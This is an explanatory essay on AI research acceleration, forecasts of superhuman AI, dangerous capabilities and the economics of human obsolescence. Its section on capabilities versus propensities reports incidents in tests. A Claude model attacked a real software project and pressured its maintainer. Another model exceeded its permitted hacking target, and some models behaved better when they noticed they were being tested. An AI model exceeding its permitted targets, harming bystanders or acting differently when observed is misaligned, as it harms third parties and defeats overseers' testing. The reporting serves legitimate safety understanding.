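Suppose the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research twice as fast. If every generation needs the same amount of work, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and an endless series of generations fits into two years. If each needs twice as much work as the last, because researchers have used up the easier ideas, every generation takes 12 months. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even as machines do more of the research. In practice, shortages of chips and electricity would prevent the first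 series from continuing indefinitely.

Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measured the quantity of code and not its quality. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it needs outside confirmation.

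In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

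METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over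 the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison from a small pilot experiment. Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, and success was easy to measure by timing the script.

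People still do the parts of research that are hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims for a full automated researcher by March 2028, but for now people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If those decisions took a fifth of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, research would go only five times faster. That would be an enormous change but would fall short of a runaway process.

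### Forecasts of superhuman AI

Such evidence has brought forecasts forward sharply. In its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now sees a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to what this field means by superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's assessment similarly, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

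The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which can support only a loose forecast. If METR's figure for Anthropic were really 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to extrapolate. Even a reliable figure of 2 for well-specified tasks might not apply to choosing what to study. But Cotra's experience is a reason not to assume that a cautious forecast is safer. The 2027 date is a serious possibility, but the published evidence doesn't justify treating it as likely.

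### Copying, speed and shared learning

A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas every new doctor has to be trained from the beginning. A copy that worked five times as fast as a person, day and night, would do as much in a week as 21 people working 40 hours each. About 48,000 such copies would equal a workforce of a million, so copying matters a great deal for both wages and safety.

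AI companies already work this way on a smaller scale. OpenAI's researchers often run several coding agents at once, and Udinmwen reports that some use up to $23,000 worth of computing on them in a day. So even though making copies is almost free, running them can be expensive.

Some work also can't be divided among copies of an AI. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems can go to a thousand copies, whereas in debugging a complex system, each repair may reveal a problem that nobody could have seen earlier. Extra copies help little with work like debugging, but faster copies do help, unless the work involves waiting for something outside the computer, such as a clinical trial.

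Shared learning could matter even more. A developer could give every copy of a model an improvement that came from one copy's experience, whereas surgeons each have to learn a new technique themselves. At present, this usually requires training a new version or passing on written notes, because a released model's internal settings don't change. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool them all, while a fraudster has to deceive a company's employees one at a time.

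Tests that compare a machine with individual people miss most of this. Burnell and colleagues, for example, leave speed out of their ten faculties. The number of copies depends on the owner's chips and budget, so no test of the model can measure it.

### Hacking and other dangerous skills

Some skills are dangerous even in a system that can do nothing else. Breaking into a well-protected computer network takes expertise that few people have. A model with that expertise makes it available to anyone who can use the model, and copies can attack many targets at once. Defenders can use the same model to find weaknesses first, but many organisations are slow to repair them.

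The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore doesn't show how they would do against an alert security team. But the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, which shows how quickly a dangerous skill can appear from one model to the next.

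Nobody could have predicted this from a definition of AGI. A machine could reach "Competent AGI" on DeepMind's grid without being able to hack anything, because the rating depends on performance across most tasks, not on any particular one. A program that could hack a bank but do little else would be far from AGI and just as dangerous to the bank.

### Physical action

Progress is slower in robotics than in software. A developer can copy software in minutes, but someone has to manufacture, power and repair every robot. Robots also learn more slowly than software by trial and error, because their errors break things. Anthropic's study of robots found that they could compete with people on cost in only 0.3% of job tasks.

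AI's dependence on people for physical work limits how far it could transform the economy by itself. An AI that designs a better chip still needs people to build the factory, install the machines and connect the power. This dependence protects less against harm, because computers control bank accounts, hospital records and power stations, and a system with access to money could pay people to do physical work for it.

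### Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger is greatest when a system has all three. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting protein structures but is neither autonomous nor general. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled, but only at driving. A chatbot that only answers questions can be general and intelligent, but it is not autonomous, because someone has to act on its answers.

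A system that lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence leaves people a way to stay in charge. Without autonomy, it depends on a person at each step. Without generality, it can't get around obstacles outside its own field, and without high intelligence, it can't outwit its supervisors. A system with all three could take over any role a person has, including the supervisor's.

*What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, sets out the feared results, which range from mass unemployment to war and the end of human control. For each, he suggests asking whether "super-capable, highly autonomous, and very general AI" would make it possible in a new way or on a new scale, whether anyone would benefit from causing it, and whether we lack institutions that would prevent it. He sees a serious problem wherever all three are true.

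Only the first of these questions is about the machine, which makes the test more useful than a definition of AGI alone. But the list weakens the claim that danger requires all three properties. It includes convincing false media, mass surveillance and help with making weapons, all of which a person could get from an obedient tool that never acts on its own. Aguirre writes that existing systems are already causing many of these harms. His account explains how people could lose control better than it explains danger in general.

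It also matters how easily a system could acquire the missing property. Autonomy is the easiest to add, because a developer can turn a chatbot into an agent by changing the software around it. Aguirre expects competition to encourage greater autonomy. For example, a military commander who checks every AI recommendation may lose to one who doesn't.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

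Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, such as its tendency to take risks, much as a locksmith can break into most houses but rarely does. Their framework, like most tests for AGI, measures only capabilities.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute's report, says that when researchers asked the model separately, it often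 answered that such an attack would be harmful. The model could recognise the harm, so a test of its moral knowledge would have missed the problem. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, object to how companies and journalists described the summer's hacking incidents. They argue that the real problem was poor security and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They are right about responsibility, since people decided to connect these systems to the internet. But poor security explains only how a model could reach an outside target, not why Mythos 5 attacked one after being told that it belonged to a real person.

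More capable models don't necessarily behave worse. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a test modelled on one incident can't rule out other kinds of misbehaviour. In a separate scenario run by the AI Security Institute, newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

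Copying a model makes even its rare misbehaviour important. If a model did something harmful in one task out of a thousand, a person using it occasionally might never notice, but copies carrying out a million tasks a day would do it a thousand times a day. Obedience alone is also no protection, because an obedient model will help a criminal as readily as anyone else.

### Whether danger begins at AGI

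Several of the dangers don't require general intelligence. A system skilled only at hacking can be dangerous, and so could one that did only AI research but produced better models every month. A general system could also be fairly harmless. If it had only the abilities of an average adult, cost more to run than an employee's salary and needed a person's approval for every action, it would be a major scientific achievement but have little effect on people's lives.

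*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes AI's capabilities from their deployment and from the transformation of society, and recommends watching for specific events. It suggests that if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or substantially automates more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption that they have plenty of time. AI is close to these thresholds but has not reached them. Astra has about even odds of completing a week-long task, on tasks cleaner than most real work, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of research.

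Developers have also set warning thresholds that don't depend on AGI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is useful because models can cross it before they become dangerous, which leaves time to respond.

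Generality still makes a system harder to keep safe. Testers can check a narrow system for the few harms its purpose makes likely, but a general one may cause harm in a way nobody thought to test, or learn a dangerous skill after its release. The better a system is at learning, the less its developers can rely on earlier tests of what it couldn't do.

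## What it would mean for humans to become obsolete

Something becomes obsolete when an alternative performs its function better for a particular user at an acceptable cost. Horses are obsolete to a haulage company but not to a jockey. Helicopters gain height much faster than people climbing stairs, but they have not made stairs obsolete because they cost too much to use for climbing a few floors. Anyone who claims that humans are obsolete has to specify the function and the user, and both are hard to specify for human beings.

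### Falling behind without getting worse

In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, the philosopher of technology John Danaher defines obsolescence as "the state of no longer being useful or used". He points out that nobody can detect it by examining the thing alone. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor well, but it can't exchange files with newer machines. The "human computers" who once did calculations for scientists and armies were as good at arithmetic as ever when electronic machines began to outperform them.

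People can also fall short because their own abilities decline, or because society wants something different, as when a priest's congregation gradually leaves. AI mainly makes people fall short by outperforming them, but the standard they are held to may then change too. Danaher suggests that if self-driving cars became safer and cheaper than human drivers, people might come to see driving oneself much as they now see drink-driving. Careful drivers would then have no use for their skill, even though they drove as well as before, and might have to stop driving even for pleasure.

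Mistaken beliefs can have the same effect. Danaher notes that people sometimes wrongly assume the elderly can no longer do a job. Similarly, a manager who knew only a model's GDPval score might replace people with a machine that could not do their jobs.

### Four senses of "obsolete"

People who say that AI could make humans obsolete may mean any of four things.

| Sense | Function | User | Humans are obsolete when |
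|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Producing goods and services | Employers and customers | Their work no longer earns a living because machines do it more cheaply |
| Political | Paying taxes, fighting, cooperating | Governments and other institutions | Institutions no longer need their consent or cooperation |
| Replacement | Running the world and carrying on its culture | Unclear | Another kind of agent takes humanity's place |
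| Purpose | Bringing about things that matter | People themselves and those they help | Their efforts lose their point |

Replacement fits the word "obsolete" least well, because humanity as a whole has no employer who could switch to something newer. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher writes that obsolescence "is not a state of nonexistence or death". But many writers use the word to mean replacement, so that meaning belongs in the table.

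Each kind of obsolescence can happen without the others. Many retired people earn nothing from work, but their grandchildren need them and politicians want their votes. A whole population could live like this on the profits of automated companies, if it owned the companies or could tax them.

Humans could become politically obsolete while they still had jobs. A government with automated soldiers and enough revenue from data centres could ignore its citizens' wishes, even if they still worked as cleaners because they were cheaper than robots. Replacement could also be sudden, for example if an AI system killed everyone with an engineered disease. In that case, people would have kept their jobs and votes until they fell ill.

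People can lose purpose in their work even when it pays well. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the DeepMind employee Aja Huang sat at the board and placed the stones where the program chose. Huang was a strong amateur player and one of AlphaGo's main programmers, but placing the stones required no skill at Go or programming. Someone who did nothing else would have a salary and a vote but little to be proud of. Big Think reports that the philosopher Sven Nyholm expects AI to leave more people with tasks for which a machine does the thinking.

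One kind of obsolescence may lead to another. For example, people who no longer earn wages can't strike, so they may lose political influence. But a forecast of mass unemployment is not enough to show whether they would.

### The claim from 1863 to 2025

In June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist, had written it. He asked what creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" and answered that people were already building it. Eventually, he wrote, "we shall find ourselves the inferior race". But he expected that the machines would need people to feed, repair and build them, and would treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. Humans would lose their power but still have plenty of work. He ended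 by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that machines would stop needing people. Robots would be able to maintain and improve themselves and carry on human culture without human genes, at which point "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He was using employment as a metaphor for the replacement of the human race, which he predicted would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

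Moravec welcomed this. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, he called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of adults. The comparison is too comforting, because parents grow old whether or not they have children, and children don't usually make food so expensive that their parents starve. Moravec described a similar risk from robots in his later book *Robot*, where he wrote that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would push the price of matter, energy and space beyond what people could pay. Governments could prevent this, he wrote, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

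Bill Joy quoted that passage with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that his own work might help create "the technology that may replace our species". He also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the crimes insane but saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning on this subject.

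Kaczynski described several fates. People might come to depend so heavily on machines' decisions that they could not turn the machines off, or a small elite might keep control and find everyone else "superfluous". A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest, while a kind one might give them food and "a wholesome hobby" but nothing important to do. His few paragraphs cover all four senses of "obsolete". Joy himself worried most about technologies that copy themselves, such as engineered germs, which could kill people regardless of how useful those people were.

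Stephen Hawking also warned that AI could replace humans. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014), he said AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". Slow evolution is a weak reason for this conclusion, because people have long adapted by learning and making tools, which is much faster. Hawking would have needed to argue that machines could outpace human learning as well. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

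In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asks separate questions about jobs, successors and control. It asks whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and then whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It uses "obsolete" as a verb, in the question about replacement rather than the one about jobs.

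The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, uses "obsolescence" in the economic sense. An introductory paragraph lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" among people's concerns and mentions extinction separately. The statement itself calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signing it is therefore evidence that someone supports a ban, but not that they expect human work to lose its value.

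The older usage persists. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane ask in the title of their 2025 paper whether AI will render humanity obsolete, but the paper is mainly about threats to human existence.

### The objection that people are not tools

A typewriter becomes obsolete when nobody wants it for typing, which is what it exists to do. One objection holds that it makes no sense to call a human being obsolete, because a person does not exist for anyone else's purposes. Danaher accepts part of this objection. He doubts that technology could make a healthy person useless for everything, because people have no fixed list of functions and keep finding new things to do.

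People have worth beyond their usefulness, but labour markets and states still treat them partly as means. An employer pays a bookkeeper to keep the books and may stop paying when software does it for less. A government may care about its citizens and also build schools because it needs skilled workers and literate soldiers. Marxists call people whom capitalist production does not need "surplus populations". The term describes only their place in production, but most people depend on production for their wages.

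Danaher concedes that institutions may adapt too slowly to rapid automation and leave some people obsolete in practice. His point that people can always find new activities also does little to solve the problem of lost income, because a bookkeeper who loses her job and takes up the violin can't live on it unless people pay to hear her play.

The objection is stronger against the claim that humanity as a whole could become obsolete. That claim requires a user other than humanity that could prefer the newer model. Moravec's candidate for that user is culture, which he expected machines to carry on without us. But people made their culture for themselves, so it would be odd to call them obsolete as its audience. Machines might still displace humanity, but calling this obsolescence implies that the machines would be an improvement, which needs a separate argument.

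### What chess shows

Since Deep Blue's victory in 1997, chess programs have become far stronger than any human player, but people still play chess, enter tournaments and watch the best players. Danaher says that humans are, strictly speaking, obsolete at chess, but that this has not spoiled the game because people value playing for its own sake. The human computers fared worse because their employers wanted only the answers.

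Chess is good evidence that people can still find an activity worthwhile after machines become better at it. Players compare themselves mostly with each other, and the strength of the best program has no effect on who wins a club championship. But human chess also depends on a rule that players may not consult a program during a game. It would be wrong for a hospital to ban a program that diagnosed patients better than its doctors just so the doctors could keep enjoying that work.

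Some people mind being surpassed by machines even in games. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019, explaining that even if he became the best human player, there would be an entity nobody could defeat.

Chess is a much less encouraging example when it comes to income. Few players make a living from the game, and those who do depend on fans, sponsors and pupils whose money comes from elsewhere. To earn $50,000 a year, a professional might need a thousand fans who each spend $50, and those fans need incomes too. If machines did nearly all other work, the fans' money would have to come mainly from property or public payments.

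### Whether effort would lose its point

Chess is an unusually easy case, because people value most other activities partly for their results. In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort has no practical use. He considers unemployment a fairly shallow problem by comparison. Even exercising to stay healthy would be unnecessary, because technology could keep people fit without it. Reaching that condition would take far more than a machine that matched human abilities, but a milder version could begin much sooner, as machines took over the useful parts of people's work.

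Danaher thinks people should welcome widespread obsolescence, as long as society treats the obsolete humanely. Most adults have to work to survive, which often means learning skills they don't want and pursuing careers they didn't choose. Once nobody expected them to be useful, they could decide for themselves how to live. He quotes the writer Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, who found that old age "liberates us from the tyranny of opinion" because others no longer judged her by the standards they applied to young women.

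He also argues that a life without usefulness need not be empty. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he holds that each activity has its own goods and virtues. Chess players, for instance, can learn to be decisive in attack and gracious in defeat, whether or not anyone needs their moves. People could therefore still develop skill and character, and cooperate with others, in a culture that valued activities for their own sake. Danaher was more worried in his 2019 book, where he argued that people should hasten the end of work, but that automating the rest of life threatened human achievement and could turn people into passive recipients of benefits.

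The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, considers a future in which AI does not kill us but does everything better than we do. In a version published in the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2026), he argues that meeting other people's significant needs is good in itself, and that the lives of nurses, teachers and bankers go better because they do this. He cites a scene from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in which the head of a robot company promises to free everyone from poverty and labour. The company's engineer, Alquist, answers that "there was something good in service and something great in humility".

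Lederman argues that Danaher's games can't replace the good of doing work that somebody needs. A retired nurse could practise bandaging as a hobby and become extremely skilful, but she would not be helping anyone. If a robot could treat patients better than she could, they would get worse care if she treated them instead. Her work was valuable partly because somebody needed it, and changing her attitude can't restore that need.

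The loss would not be total, though, because people sometimes need a particular person. A child who wants her father at the school play does not want a substitute, however capable, and a more efficient visitor could not replace a friend. Danaher likewise counts friendship and family among the things people value for more than their results.

It is unclear how much of human life this protects. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises an article by the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who points out that AI doctors already get higher ratings than human ones for bedside manner and that AI companions are available at any hour. Patients may prefer a kind-sounding machine to a hurried stranger without wanting one in place of their friends. But many caring jobs consist of looking after strangers, so Lederman's worry applies to those jobs as much as to banking.

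Danaher's solution would also come too late for many people. He imagines Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens and finishes twenty years of training just as a robot surpasses him. Danaher admits that this is bad for Albert, but suggests he might have wanted something else in a culture that did not treat a career as the main route to fulfilment. Such a culture may help children who grow up in it, but not adults like Albert who grew up without it.

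Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes the common reply that people can find the goods of work elsewhere, often in better activities, and considers the challenges of a transitional era. The speed of change matters a great deal. If machines overtook surgeons over fifty years, most practicing surgeons could finish their careers and students could choose something else. If it took five years, a whole generation of surgeons would be overtaken before they could finish their careers.

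## Whether human work would lose its value

The argument that AGI would make human work economically obsolete, so that it no longer earned people a living, has four premises:

1. Machines will be able to do every task that people do for pay.
2. They will do it more cheaply.
3. Their number can grow without the limits that apply to the human population.
4. Buyers do not care whether a person or a machine does the work.

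If all four are true, no employer will pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work, and that may be too little to live on.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) goes further, concluding that wages fall to zero, but its equations do not support this. In one of its models, the wage is βAK^α L^(β−1), where A is productivity, K is the stock of machines including AGI, L is the amount of human labour, and β is between 0 and 1. Because the exponent β−1 is negative, the wage rises as firms employ fewer people and approaches infinity as employment approaches zero. The formula describes an economy that always needs some human labour, so it can't show what would happen in one that needs none.

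In more careful models, wages fall to the cost of the machine that could replace the worker. That might be enough to live on comfortably or far too little, depending mainly on the price of machines and of the things people have to buy.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

A job can become more valuable when a machine takes over most of it. Suppose a surveyor spends one hour visiting a site and nine hours drawing up the plan. If software does the drawing for almost nothing, the surveyor can visit ten sites in the time one job used to take. As long as there are enough customers and the price of a plan falls by less than nine-tenths, an hour of the surveyor's time earns more than before. Economists call a step like the site visit a bottleneck, because it limits how many plans can be finished.

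Radiology may be a case where AI has increased demand for human workers. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that hospitals want more radiologists now that AI can read scans, because each radiologist gets through far more images (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). People had predicted that AI would make the profession useless.

An AI that can do 90% of the tasks in an occupation will not necessarily cut its wages by 90%, and may raise them. But the remaining tasks protect workers only while machines can't do them. If a surveyor's remaining task were visiting the site, and a machine could do that too, an hour of the surveyor's work would be worth no more than an hour of the machine's. Current systems are a long way from doing every task in much of the economy, since they still fail at most freelance projects.

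Machines that can do a task may still be too expensive to use. In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, Song (2026) treats what AGI can do as a ceiling on automation and models adoption as a slower process that speeds up once replacing a worker costs less than the wage. Song also concludes that near-complete automation would drive profits to zero, but this depends on the Marxian assumption that only human labour creates new value. The distinction between ability and adoption is useful even without that assumption. The gap between them can be large, since robots can already do most physical job tasks but almost never more cheaply than people.

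### What comparative advantage guarantees

People could still find work even if machines were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by doing what it is least bad at. The economist David Ricardo used it to explain trade between countries, and it applies equally to trade between people and the owners of machines. The table gives an invented example.

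| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Reports given up for each lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is 20 times as productive as the person at writing reports but only five times as productive at teaching, so the person should teach. The two lessons she gives in an hour would have taken the machine twelve minutes. It can use that time to write four more reports.

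Those twelve minutes also limit her wage. If a machine-hour costs $50, nobody will pay her more than $10 an hour, because a machine could give the same two lessons for $10. If the price of a machine-hour falls to $5, her wage can't exceed $1. Someone will still gain by hiring her, provided that machine time costs something and the law allows such a low wage. With a minimum wage of $8, she could have a job when a machine-hour costs $50, but not when it costs $5.

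The fall in her wage from $10 to $1 an hour is less harmful than it looks, because the machines' products also become cheaper. An hour of her work is worth 0.2 machine-hours whatever a machine-hour costs, so her hourly wage buys two lessons or four reports in both cases. But her rent may not fall with her wage. If a room still costs $600 a month, she would have to work 600 hours to pay for it instead of 60, and a full-time month has only about 170.

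The rent might even rise, if companies wanted the same land for data centres or solar panels. Food and heating could become more expensive for similar reasons. Moravec saw this danger in competition between robot industries. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade is possible, but whether people can live on the proceeds depends on the price of land, energy and other goods that machines cannot make plentiful.

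The example also leaves out the time it takes to instruct workers and correct their mistakes. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses the idea that humans would be to AGI as ants are to humans. People don't employ ants, partly because giving them instructions would be more trouble than doing the job. An optimist can reply that even ants would be worth trading with if they saved people time for better things. But if a machine had to spend twelve minutes of every hour explaining the lesson to the teacher and correcting her mistakes, it would save no time, and its owner would gain nothing by hiring her at any wage.

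### Complements and substitutes

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to increase their ratio of machines to workers by 2%. A standard formula in which σ stays constant is the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two equally weighted inputs it is

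Y = (½M^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, M is the quantity of machines and L is the quantity of human labour. When σ is below 1, machines and labour are complements, like lorries and drivers. A second lorry is of little use to a firm with one driver. When σ is above 1, machines and labour are substitutes, and when it is infinite, one can replace the other at a fixed rate.

Suppose the economy starts with one unit of machines and one of labour. Output is then 1, the wage is 0.5, and workers receive half of all income, whatever the elasticity. The table shows what happens if the quantity of machines grows a hundredfold.

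| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1% |

If σ is below 1, machines and labour are complements, so adding machines makes labour the scarce input and workers receive almost all the income. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and nearly all the income goes to the owners of machines. Yet the wage does not fall in any of the three cases, and it rises most when σ is 2. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), a second paper by Stiefenhofer, uses a CES function with four inputs and again concludes that wages fall to zero. But in its formula, when the inputs are substitutes, labour's share goes to zero while the wage grows.

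More machines can still lower wages in ways that this simple formula leaves out. They may compete with people for a scarce third input, such as land. Engineers may also teach machines to do tasks that only people could do before, which changes the formula.

Nobody knows which elasticity would apply to AGI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. All such estimates come from earlier technology, so they may not apply to AGI. A spreadsheet may complement an accountant, but a machine that can do everything she does is a substitute for her.

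### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model this change by dividing all work into tiny tasks and ranking them by how much computing a machine needs for each. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a frontier that moves up the ranking over time. Korinek and Suh treat the tasks as complements and assume that a unit of capital does as much of any automated task as one worker.

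In this model, automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer of those tasks. As automation spreads, wages rise at first and later fall. Once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, workers are no longer scarce and earn only as much as the capital that could replace them.

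With ten units of capital for each worker, that point comes when machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wage growth speeds up until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then wages start to plunge at about 83% and lose some 85% of their value. The final threshold depends only on the quantities of capital and labour, so a different elasticity would not change it. More capital would raise it, so the outcome depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment.

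They simulate four versions of this race:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
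| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, followed by a long series of harder tasks | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

In the simulations, output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario. Their deadlines of 20 and 5 years come from a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so they are not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

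With the published parameters, the collapse in the model is a 64% fall in the wage, from about 1.40 to 0.50. The final wage is what workers would earn in the model if nobody had ever automated anything. Today's workers earn more than that because machines help them with some tasks while leaving others to people. Full automation removes this advantage. Korinek and Suh assumed for simplicity that one unit of capital replaces one worker, and the exact size of the fall depends on this assumption.

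The common objection that new technology creates new jobs is persuasive for AI that can do most tasks, but much weaker for AI that can do all of them. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, did not exist a few years ago, but it consists of old mental steps such as reading a text, judging it and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do every such step could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

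Scarce resources make the results worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The limited resource holds back investment, so automation outpaces it even though some tasks always remain for people. But automating research could raise wages, because new ideas would make both workers and machines more productive.

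### Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed"

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a more cheerful conclusion about wages and a gloomier one about how much people would matter. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. (He has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

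He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, does not. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

In the long run, a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing needed to replace her. If that computing could otherwise produce $40,000 worth of goods a year, she can earn up to $40,000 a year, but her wage will not grow with the economy. If total wages stayed at $12 trillion while output grew from $20 trillion to $1,200 trillion, labour's share would fall from 60% to 1%. Restrepo predicts that labour's share will approach zero. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in an AGI world "we would not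 be missed".

For the same reason, comparative advantage does not reserve any essential occupation for people. If machines wrote all the reports and people gave all the lessons, a growing supply of machines would produce ever more reports, while the number of lessons stayed the same. An economy that needed both would use machines to teach as well. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices.

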